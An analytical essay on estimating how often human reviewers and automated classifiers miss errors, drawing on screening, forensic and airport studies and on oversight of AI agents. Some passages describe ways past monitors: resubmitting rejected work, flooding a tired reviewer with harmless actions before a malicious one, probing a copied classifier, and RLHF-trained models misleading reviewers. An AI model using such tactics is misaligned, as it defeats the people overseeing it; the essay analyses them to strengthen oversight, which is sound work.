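The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its criterion that AI-supported reading be no more than 20% worse, but the lower rate could be due to chance.

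The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The two groups were randomised and equally large, so they should have contained similar numbers of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years under ordinary reading. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

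Ordinary double reading missed 26% of the cancers in its group. If the two readers' errors were independent, each reader would have to miss 51% to produce that result. More plausibly, many of the cancers were invisible or barely visible at screening, so a second reader had little chance of finding them. The trial had no group with one radiologist and no AI, so it cannot show how much the second radiologist normally adds. It does show that a screening programme can drop most second readings without finding fewer cancers, if the AI selects the examinations that still get two readers and also helps the radiologists read them.

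### Automation bias as dependence on a machine

A person who reviews an item after seeing a machine's verdict is also a second check. Automation bias makes this person more likely to miss an error that the machine has missed, so the two checks are not independent. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Omission is the greater danger when a classifier passes an item without comment.

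*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
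|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists working alone were as accurate as the first column shows, the handbook's weight *a* would be about 75% for the inexperienced group and 45% for the very experienced one. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in that column, so the true weights are likely to be lower. Experience still gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. The experiment compared each radiologist with themselves, which removes differences between people, but the AI was simulated and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. Radiologists using a real product would see fewer wrong suggestions, and the low-prevalence effect might make them less watchful.

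Wrong advice can also make people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level. Correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, so participants were using the advice but had difficulty telling good from bad. The paper also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. *The unintended negative consequences* cites a randomised study of physicians using a language model, which also found automation bias when the model was wrong.

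Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that its verdict does not influence theirs. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of anchoring, meaning that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. This supports having reviewers judge first, but the evidence is about agreement and does not establish how many more errors they would catch. Reviewers who judge first can still make the same mistake as the machine if both look at the same misleading invoice.

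Hiding the machine's advice until the reviewer has judged also takes time, because the reviewer has to do a full review without help. Seeing the advice early can be useful, too. In MASAI, radiologists guided by the AI's marks found more cancers without recalling a larger share of healthy women. Hiding the advice makes most sense when the reviewer is there to catch the machine's mistakes. When the purpose is to find as many problems as possible and the machine detects things that people overlook, the reviewer could judge first, then see the machine's findings and be allowed to add problems to the list but not remove any.

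### A person and a classifier checking the same commands

The experiment with swapped commands lets us count how often a person and a machine miss the same error. The following overlap comes from Anthropic's figures for the 1,053 testers and the classifier.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
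| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, and chance alone would rarely reduce that to 6. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The testers and the classifier apparently found some of the same commands hard to recognise as dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give the number of distinct commands, so one or two difficult ones may account for much of the overlap.

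On the handbook's scale, a tester who checks after the classifier has a weight *a* of about 62%, between high and complete dependence. When the classifier checks after the tester, the same counts give about 1%. The classifier blocked 88% of the commands that testers approved, almost the same as its 89% overall. The testers approved nearly everything, so the commands they missed closely matched the whole set and were not unusually hard for the classifier. A level of dependence therefore applies to a particular order of checks and is a poor measure of how similar the two checkers are.

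Together, the two checks caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier added 76 percentage points to the testers' detection rate, while the testers added 0.6 points to the classifier's. In the example pipeline, a classifier as accurate as this one would miss about 2.2 of the 20 daily errors. Reviewers who caught 5.2% of those would stop one error every nine working days, at a cost of more than $50,000 in review time.

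However, the testers in the experiment were not reviewing commands that a classifier had already passed. Real reviewers in that position could do worse, because dangerous commands would be about nine times as rare in what they saw, and knowing that a classifier had approved each command would encourage them to trust it. They could also do better if they were specialists with time to investigate, or if they saw only the few commands that the classifier was least sure about. The overlap counts are good evidence against assuming that a person will catch 13.6% of what a classifier misses, but they do not establish that the right figure is 5.2%.

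Letting people overrule blocks could remove much of the classifier's benefit. If the testers had been able to overrule every block, and had behaved as they did in the experiment, they would have released 800 of the 937 blocked commands. Detection would have fallen from 89% to 13%. An explicit warning would probably have made them more cautious, but each wrong override would still reduce the classifier's benefit. Claude Code restricts overrides for the most serious cases. According to Anthropic, its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

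### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a second human check for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a camera recording against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

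Because both people must confirm the match, either can prevent action on it. If each would reject 70% of false matches, the deployer would act on 9% of them if the two checks were independent and on 30% if they always gave the same verdict. The word "separately" rules out a joint confirmation, but it does not clearly prevent the second person from knowing the first one's verdict, and it does not require them to use different evidence. Under Recital 73 of the Act, both people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic record of the two verifications in the system's logs can be sufficient. Such a record would show that two people had confirmed the match, but it would look much the same whether or not the second person knew the first one's verdict.

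The task also makes shared mistakes more likely. An identification system selects the faces that most resemble the person sought, so its false matches will often look like that person to both reviewers. Both also know that the system has proposed a match, which exposes them to the same automation bias. A deployer could reduce this influence by showing each reviewer several similar faces without revealing which one the system chose, and by withholding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided.

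## Why a human check is harder to characterise than an automated one

Calculations about queues, deadlines, costs and second checks all start from a detection rate *h* and a false rejection rate *f*, but few reviewers could say where their own figures come from. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey by Murrie and colleagues, who asked 183 forensic examiners how often their disciplines produce false positives. Some said such errors were impossible, while others put the rate for pattern evidence as high as 50%, and 79% could not name a source for their estimate.

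A common explanation is that measuring a person's *h* and *f* takes more work than measuring those of software, and that the results go out of date sooner. This argument has six premises, some of which apply almost as much to automated checks as to people.

### Running the same item twice

An engineer can run a classifier on the same command a hundred times and count how often the verdict changes. Repeating the test on a person is harder, because they may remember the item and partly repeat their first verdict. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviews how radiology experiments deal with this. After gaps of a few minutes to a few days, readers recognise images slightly better than chance, but in one study they had no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. The median gap in the reviewed experiments was only 14 days. *Bringing light to the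 reading room*, a study of lighting and brain scans, left more than six months between readings.

Radiologists' memory for images is also fairly poor. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) showed 33 radiologists a set of chest X-rays at least a day after a first session. Half of the X-rays were new images of patients from that session. The radiologists recognised 50% of those patients and wrongly thought they recognised 20% of the others. Identical images would probably be easier to recognise, but an organisation that can wait two months can retest a reviewer on the same items.

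Experts have often changed their minds when researchers gave them the same cases twice. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 102 radiologists who read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed the diagnosis in 21% of cases. Among 13 physicians who read 300 spine images twice, the typical physician did so in 13%. The changes were concentrated in cases where experts disagreed with each other, and the rate of change varied much more between cases than between experts.

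Repeated readings also show how consistent a reviewer is, which *h* alone does not. If a reviewer rejects an item with probability *P* on each of two independent readings, the verdicts differ with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*). If the example reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each error, the verdicts would differ on 42% of errors. If the reviewer instead always catches the same 70% of errors and always misses the rest, the verdicts would never differ. In both cases *h* is 0.70, but a second look would help only in the first.

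Fingerprint examiners fall between these extremes. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months without telling them that they had seen the prints before. Examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions overall, but only 30% of those that had wrongly ruled out a match. In the original test, they had made that error on 8.8% of matching pairs. They were more likely to make it on a pair they had previously got wrong, but most of the errors did not recur. The second look did not necessarily correct the rest, because most changed decisions became "inconclusive".

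Software can vary between runs as well. When Turan used a language model to score the same 125 agent actions three times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, his measure of error ranged from 0.372 to 0.378. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared how one expert reader and three families of language models divided Sumerian myths into segments and labelled them. In runs months apart, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The models also varied, but with no such consistent pattern. A tester therefore needs repeated runs of both, but can repeat the software's runs without a waiting period.

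### The cost of a sample

To estimate a detection rate to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

*n* = 1.96² · *h*(1 − *h*) / *m*²

erroneous items. For a reviewer who misses 30% of errors and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 323. At a prevalence of 1%, ordinary work supplies that many errors in about 32,300 reviews, which take 1,615 hours and cost about $97,000 at $3 each. The example team of 20 gets through them in 16 working days. A single reviewer needs 323 working days, or well over a year.

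The organisation has records only of the errors the reviewer caught. To count the errors the reviewer missed, someone has to recheck the approved items with a more reliable method. The false rejection rate is much easier to estimate because sound items are plentiful. About 1,825 of them are enough to measure a rate of 5% to within one percentage point, and one reviewer sees that many in less than four weeks.

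Breast cancer screening has the same difficulty. *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee et al., 2013) gives an incidence of about 7 cancers per 1,000 women. The ten readers in the study read a median of 6,000 examinations a year, so a typical reader would see about 42 cancers a year and need nearly eight years to see 323. The researchers wanted ten missed cancers from each reader's previous five years of work, but could not find that many for half of the readers.

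Software can easily replay a labelled set, but someone still has to collect it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, shows that harmless cases are much easier to collect than dangerous ones. Auto mode's classifier has two stages: a fast filter checks each command and tends towards blocking, then a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags, using written reasoning.

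| Test set | Items | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% of harmless actions blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| Real dangerous actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The 0.4% figure is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate has an interval of about 9% to 30%, so the classifier's true detection rate on dangerous actions could be from 70% to 91%. Estimating it to within 5 points would take about 217 dangerous actions. Anthropic says the test set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it.

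Generating test cases solves the shortage but changes what the tester measures. The classifier's miss rate was three times as high on real dangerous actions as on generated ones. The 52 real actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangers that nobody noticed. Any test set built from human reports has this gap, whether it is used to test people or software.

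An automated check is easier to characterise mainly because a tester can try several designs on the same items. Anthropic gave versions of the classifier different amounts of information and compared their results. A version that also received the agent's explanations and tool outputs did worse on the set of real dangerous actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A tester who tried three screen layouts on one human reviewer with the same 52 items would have to wait weeks between rounds, and could not separate the effect of the layout from that of practice.

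### Behaviour under test

People may work differently when they know they are being tested, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, but analyse ordinary samples only once. There is also anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work to concentrate on the test. A detection rate measured this way describes the best a laboratory can do.

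Reviewers can do better or worse in a test than in their everyday work. Soh and colleagues tested readers on mammograms they had already interpreted at work. The readers' verdicts agreed with their original ones at 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the 0.77 for readers who took the same test twice. Accuracy tended to be higher in the test, possibly because the readers found more of the cancers. But in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in a laboratory test with the same mammograms, and differed less from one another. A designer therefore cannot estimate everyday accuracy by subtracting a few points from a test score.

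A test can also change the reviewers. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a training set and learned immediately whether they had been right. On the next set, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher and their specificity 18.5% lower. The sets contained different cases, which may explain part of this, but the pattern suggests that the feedback made them more willing to call something abnormal. An organisation that measured *h* and *f* with such a test would change both in the process.

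The difficulty of the test items can affect a reviewer's measured error rate more than knowing that it is a test. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) discuss commercial tests in which firearm examiners decide whether bullets came from a particular gun. The false-match rate is usually 1% or less, but it was nearly 20% on the three difficult comparisons in one 2023 test. Examiners knew they were being tested in both cases. The head of the company that sells the tests has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Scurich and Albright conclude that weaknesses in the design make it hard to separate the examiners' performance from the properties of the test.

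Blind testing addresses much of the concern that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. In Neuman, Hundl and colleagues' *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center created mock cases that looked like ordinary police submissions. The examiners made no false matches and ruled out no true ones, but a second examiner verified every comparison, so the results describe the laboratory's procedure and not one person's detection rate. The programme also produced only 51 cases in five and a half years. From mid-2018, its target was one mock case a month, or about 5% of the firearms section's usual output. For each case, staff had to fire real guns and imitate police packaging. Disguising a test item in a digital pipeline, such as an invoice with a false total, should take much less work because there is no physical evidence to prepare.

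A fixed rule gives the same answer in a test as in ordinary use. A language model might respond differently to a command that looks artificial, so a tester should make test cases realistic for automated reviewers too.

### A team without a version number

Reviewers with the same job can perform very differently. OBG Management (2008) summarises a study of 123 radiologists who interpreted 35,895 diagnostic mammograms. Their sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100% and their false-positive rate from 0% to 16%. Sensitivity varied widely even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, which suggests that they differed in skill as well as strictness. Part of the range is probably due to chance, since the radiologists interpreted fewer than 300 mammograms each on average. If each had seen only ten cancers and all had the median sensitivity of 79%, chance alone would have produced results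 from about 40% to 100%.

Adding one reviewer can change a team's overall rejection rate. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones to judge whether texts showed stigma. The returning annotators flagged 30.0% and 24.7% of items, and the new one flagged 66.7%. If they had been a review team sharing the work equally, the rejection rate would have risen from about 27% to 40% with no change in the items.

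Small samples make such changes hard to detect in *h*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 0.70 to 0.60, a tester needs about 350 errors from before the change and 350 from after it. The example team encounters 350 errors in 18 working days, so its manager could notice a fall across the whole team within a month. A single reviewer would take well over a year to encounter each set of 350, and in that time may gain experience, change duties or leave.

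A software version number does not always identify the check that is running. Anthropic's evaluation used a classifier based on the model Sonnet 4.6, with a fixed set of instructions and three parts that users can edit, covering which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. A user who rewrites those parts is running a check with an unknown miss rate, even though the product and model names are unchanged.

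The underlying model also matters. When Turan replaced Haiku with the stronger Sonnet, his measure of error fell from 0.373 to 0.351. At the lowest-cost setting, Sonnet could approve a few actions itself, while Haiku had to escalate them all. The difference was small and came from one run of each model. Still, if a supplier replaced the model without changing the product name or telling customers, *h* and *f* could change for every customer on the same day. A customer who has kept a labelled set and thinks to rerun it can detect the change within hours.

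Copies of a program also share their failures. Suppose an unusual fault appears in ten items that go to ten different reviewers, each with an independent 30% chance of missing it. All ten would miss it about six times in a million. If the items instead go to ten copies of a classifier that cannot recognise 30% of fault types, the chance that all ten get through is 30%. Both arrangements detect 70% of faults on average, but the classifier is far more likely to miss a whole series of identical errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the concern to different models, which can be similar enough to weaken one model's oversight of another.

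People's mistakes are not fully independent either. No two of the fingerprint examiners studied by Ulery and colleagues made the same false match, but they often missed the same true matches. Shared errors are also easier to correct in software, because a developer who fixes a classifier's blind spot fixes it in every copy, whereas a manager who finds that one reviewer misunderstands a tax rule still has to ask whether the others do too.

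### Items without an agreed answer

A detection rate requires someone to decide which items are erroneous, and people often disagree about this. In the study of stigma, annotators agreed on whether a text was stigmatising 66% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.40, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar pairs of AI responses were. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning. Each person was highly consistent when shown the same pair again later, so much of the disagreement reflected stable differences of opinion.

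Agreement can be much higher when the question is well defined. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), annotators used a fixed list of defects to judge whether descriptions of research ideas were complete enough to implement. They agreed 92% to 96% of the time, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 to 0.92. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two people reviewed 32 records of AI agents at work. They agreed 87.5% to 100% of the time on observable facts, such as whether the agent had looked at the relevant part of the screen, but less often on whether it had interpreted or diagnosed the problem. An organisation can therefore reduce disagreement by asking reviewers narrower questions, but the answers may not settle whether an action is acceptable.

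Turan reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 on how risky agent actions are. That figure comes from three personas played by a language model, so it is not evidence of how much people disagree. Turan leaves measuring human disagreement to future work.

Reviewers' measured accuracy can depend heavily on how inconclusive verdicts are counted. In the Houston programme, 143 comparisons involved bullets or cartridge cases from different guns. Examiners correctly ruled out a match in 37 and called the other 106 inconclusive. The laboratory counted no errors, because it accepts an inconclusive verdict when the evidence is poor. If the examiners' task was to recognise that the guns were different, they succeeded only 26% of the time. Ulery and colleagues note that there is no absolute criterion for when an examiner should reach a conclusion, and that laboratories use a second examiner's opinion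 instead.

The measurements are especially sensitive to wrong labels when errors are rare. Suppose an auditor of the example pipeline identifies all 20 errors but also labels 1% of the 1,980 sound items as errors. The auditor's list then has about 40 items, half of them sound. The reviewer catches 14 of the real errors and rejects one of the sound items on the list, so the measured detection rate is 0.38 instead of 0.70. A classifier with a true detection rate of 0.83 and few false rejections would score about 0.42 on the same list.

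In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its evaluation, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. Careful people could disagree about whether the request covers that action, and so about how to label it. Anthropic has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

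### Work that adapts to its reviewer

Human feedback can make errors in AI output harder for reviewers to spot. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. If raters sometimes approve errors that look convincing, the training rewards those errors too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model learned to mislead human reviewers without anyone intending it. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge the model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

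Later work has undermined this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and experiments and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and made it easy for the model to earn rewards without doing the task. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which is a good reason to retest reviewers when the model changes. However, the 2024 percentages are a poor guide to how much *h* will fall.

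Output can also get past a reviewer without any training if an agent resubmits rejected work. Suppose each submission of an erroneous item goes to a different reviewer with an independent 70% chance of catching it. The chance that someone approves the item is 30% after one attempt, 51% after two and 66% after three. Sending it back to the same person would help, because that person may remember it, although the same memory makes people hard to retest. A classifier that gives consistent verdicts would usually block an identical command again, so the agent would have to change it.

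An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulated an attack in which one malicious action follows many harmless ones. The simulated reviewer, taken from his earlier experiment, starts to tire after 25 reviews. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions, and its success rate then rose towards the same maximum of about 80%. The size of the effect depends on the assumed fatigue curve, but the attack would work on any reviewer who becomes less careful as reviews accumulate.

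Automated checks do not tire, but the work they check can also be adapted to pass them. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because they could lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe. A designer could hide the same explanations from a human reviewer. The ease of rerunning an automated check can be a weakness, since an attacker with a copy of the classifier can try thousands of variations in private until one passes. An attacker would find it much harder to rehearse against a company's reviewers without being noticed.

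### Differences in kind and differences of cost

An organisation with a large enough budget could overcome some of these obstacles to characterising human reviewers. Others would remain, or would affect automated checks just as much.

| Premise | Type of difference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person cannot be rerun on the same item | Partly in kind | A long gap removes conscious memory, but the person also changes during it |
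| Samples are expensive | Cost | Both need rare, labelled errors, but people also need paid time for every test |
| People react to being tested | Mostly cost | Blind tests avoid the reaction if the items are realistic |
| Reviewers differ and change | Partly in kind | More data can describe the differences, but nobody can restore an earlier team |
| The right answer is disputed | No basic difference | The same labels determine both error rates |
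| The work adapts | No basic difference | Agents and attackers can adapt to either kind of check |

An engineer can save a program, copy it and return it to an earlier state, and so can test exactly the version that will run and compare two designs on the same items from the same starting point. This is impossible with a person, who learns something from every item. A measured *h* for a review team therefore describes particular people during a particular period, and applying it to next month's work assumes that they and their conditions have stayed much the same.

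If a supplier can change a rented classifier at any time and the customer cannot keep the old version, the customer's measurements may also describe something that no longer exists. But the customer can still retest the new version much faster than a manager can retest a team of reviewers.

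## Ways to estimate how often reviewers are wrong

A pipeline records the errors that its reviewers caught, but not the ones they approved. Checking the example pipeline's 113 daily rejections will show that 14 were real errors. A team with a detection rate of 0.70 would catch 14 of 20 errors a day, and a team with a rate of 0.35 would catch 14 of 40. The records would look the same, although 6 errors a day would escape the first team and 26 would escape the second.

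The same follow-up is enough to estimate the false rejection rate, *f*. It shows that 99 of the rejected items were sound. Because nearly all items are sound, *f* is about 0.05 whether the stream contained 20 errors or 40.

Automated checks have the same gap in their records. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers examined all 316 warnings in a sample of 60 papers to learn how many were correct, but they had to insert 90 errors into 15 papers to learn how many mistakes the system caught.

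### Seeded errors

An organisation can place a known number of errors in the review stream and count how many the reviewers reject. The result is a good estimate of *h* if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones and reviewers behave as they would without them.

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea of adding test items to a reviewer's work to a 1964 discussion by Broadbent of people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods. Many airports now use a version called *threat image projection*. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button if they suspect a threat, and a message immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, they examine the bag again without it.

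Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. With about 100 projections per screener, the scores distinguished good screeners from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. The number needed for that reliability rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because average scores had risen and screeners differed less. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images.

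The researchers then compared these scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher projection scores did better in the covert tests, but screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. The scores were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overestimated how many real threats they would find. The covert tests are also an imperfect standard, because their difficulty depended on the airport's protocol for choosing and placing the items.

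The airport's system could not measure the false rejection rate because it counted every rejected bag, including the many that screeners reject for rule violations such as large bottles of liquid. Some other systems show screeners whole stored images of bags, with and without threats, and can therefore measure the rates of both missed threats and false rejections.

#### Seeding an approval stream

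*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to test reviewers of AI agents by adding made-up failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses to the approval stream. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI developers to report the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their staff. They point out that US regulators already require similar tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories.

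According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a seeded-error test of the people who review monitors' warnings at these companies. Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands used seeded errors, but its participants were paid testers approving their own agents' commands.

We would also learn little about human reviewers from the proposed measure alone. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, so nearly all seeded flaws would get past human review because nobody looked at them. That is worth knowing, but to estimate *h*, a tester has to place errors among the items that people review.

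If seeded errors make up 2% of the stream in the example pipeline, a reviewer who checks 100 items a day sees 2 of them a day. At that rate, it takes about 160 working days to collect the 323 errors needed for a margin of 5 percentage points. The whole team of 20 sees 40 a day and needs about eight working days. The extra reviewing costs $120 a day, plus the work of preparing the errors, and a team at full capacity would have to leave 40 real items unread each day to make time for it.

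The pipeline must also stop a seeded error from doing harm if the reviewer approves it. For example, a finance team could mark a false invoice in a field that reviewers cannot see and have the payment system discard it.

#### How seeding can mislead

Seeding errors into 2% of the stream raises their prevalence from 1% to about 3%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. If the example reviewer minimises total cost and takes missing a seeded error as seriously as missing a real one, the best cut-off falls from 1.64 to about 1.13. This raises the detection rate from 0.70 to 0.85 and the false rejection rate from 5% to 13%. Real people probably adjust in the same direction but by less, as they did in the search experiments.

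If an organisation seeds the stream for a month and then stops, the detection rate measured that month will be higher than the rate in ordinary work. If it always seeds the stream, reviewers do detect more errors in ordinary work, but they also wrongly reject more items.

The difficulty of the seeded errors can change the result even more. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the ratings wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI reviewers of scientific papers, as most of the systems it tested caught a larger share of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. A tester could therefore obtain a high or low value of *h* for the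 same reviewer by choosing easier or harder errors.

Test items copied from errors that once escaped review are better than invented ones, although they leave out the kinds of error that nobody has ever noticed. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of representative items and allowing for differences in their difficulty. A large library also makes it harder for reviewers to memorise the items.

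### Blind re-review of approved items

Re-review uses the pipeline's own errors, so nobody has to invent any. A second person checks a random sample of approved items without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The error rate in the sample then gives an estimate of how many errors escaped, and

*h* = errors caught / (errors caught + estimated errors that escaped)

Estimating reviewer error by having a second person check a sample assumes that this person recognises every error in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends judging past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answers, then comparing those answers with what reviewers decide under a normal workload.

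Errors are rare among approved items, which makes the method slow. In the example pipeline, 6 of the 1,887 items approved each day are wrong, or about 0.3%. A daily sample of 200 items contains 0.64 errors on average, and a re-reviewer who catches 70% of them finds about one every two days. Even a perfect re-reviewer would find about 64 errors in 100 working days, enough to place *h* between roughly 0.65 and 0.75. Re-reviewing the sample at 3 minutes per item costs $600 a day, and a careful re-review would take longer.

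Errors that the re-reviewer misses make the original reviewers seem more accurate than they are. The table shows the average estimate that each of three re-reviewers would produce.

| Re-reviewer | Estimated escaped errors per day | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 6 | 0.70 |
| Catches 70%, independently of the first reviewer | 4.2 | 0.77 |
| Catches 35%, because the same errors fool both | 2.1 | 0.87 |

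False rejections have the opposite effect. A re-reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of sound items would flag about 10 of them in a daily sample of 200, or more than 20 for each real error found. If the organisation counted every flagged item as an escaped error, it would estimate a detection rate of about 0.12. Someone therefore has to confirm each finding.

The re-reviewer may also look less carefully, knowing that errors are rare among approved items. Mixing in items with known errors helps with this, hides which items the first reviewer approved, and shows how many errors the re-reviewer misses. If the re-reviewer catches 70% of the known errors, the organisation can divide the 4.2 errors in the table's second row by 0.70 to recover the true figure of 6. The correction is too small if the known errors are easier to find than the ones that escaped, which is likely because the first reviewer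 has already missed the escaped ones.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for errors if two reviewers check the same items without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose the example pipeline's 20 daily errors reach two reviewers, and one finds 14, the other finds 12, and 9 of the errors they find are the same.

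| | Reviewer B found | Reviewer B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A found | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Reviewer A missed | 3 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 12 | unknown | unknown |

Reviewer B found 9 of the 14 errors that A found, or 64%. If B finds the same share of all errors, the 12 errors that B found are 64% of the total, and

estimated total = 14 × 12 / 9 = 18.7

The two reviewers found 17 different errors between them. The method estimates that 1.7 remain, but the true number is 3. It also estimates A's detection rate at 9 out of 12, or 0.75, slightly above the true rate of 0.70.

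One day's result is very sensitive to chance. With 8 errors in common instead of 9, the estimated total would be 21, and with 10 it would be 16.8. An organisation can reduce this uncertainty by combining results from many days.

More data will not correct for dependence. In general, the estimate approaches

true total × (*h*A × *h*B) / (share of errors that both find)

where *h*A and *h*B are the two detection rates. If the reviewers find errors independently, the share that both find equals *h*A × *h*B and the estimate is right. If they tend to find the same errors, they have more in common than independence would produce, and the estimate is too low. The calculation treats a large overlap as a sign that few errors remain, when it may only mean that both reviewers find the easy ones.

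On the residual-error curve, for example, 4 of the 20 errors are impossible to find. If two reviewers each find 14 of the other 16, they will have 12.25 in common on average, so the estimated total is 14 × 14 / 12.25 = 16. The estimate leaves out those 4 errors, so each reviewer's detection rate comes out as 0.875 instead of 0.70.

Automated reviewers, at least, can all miss the same error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. Litvak knew about the other seven only because he had planted them, and all seven were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper.

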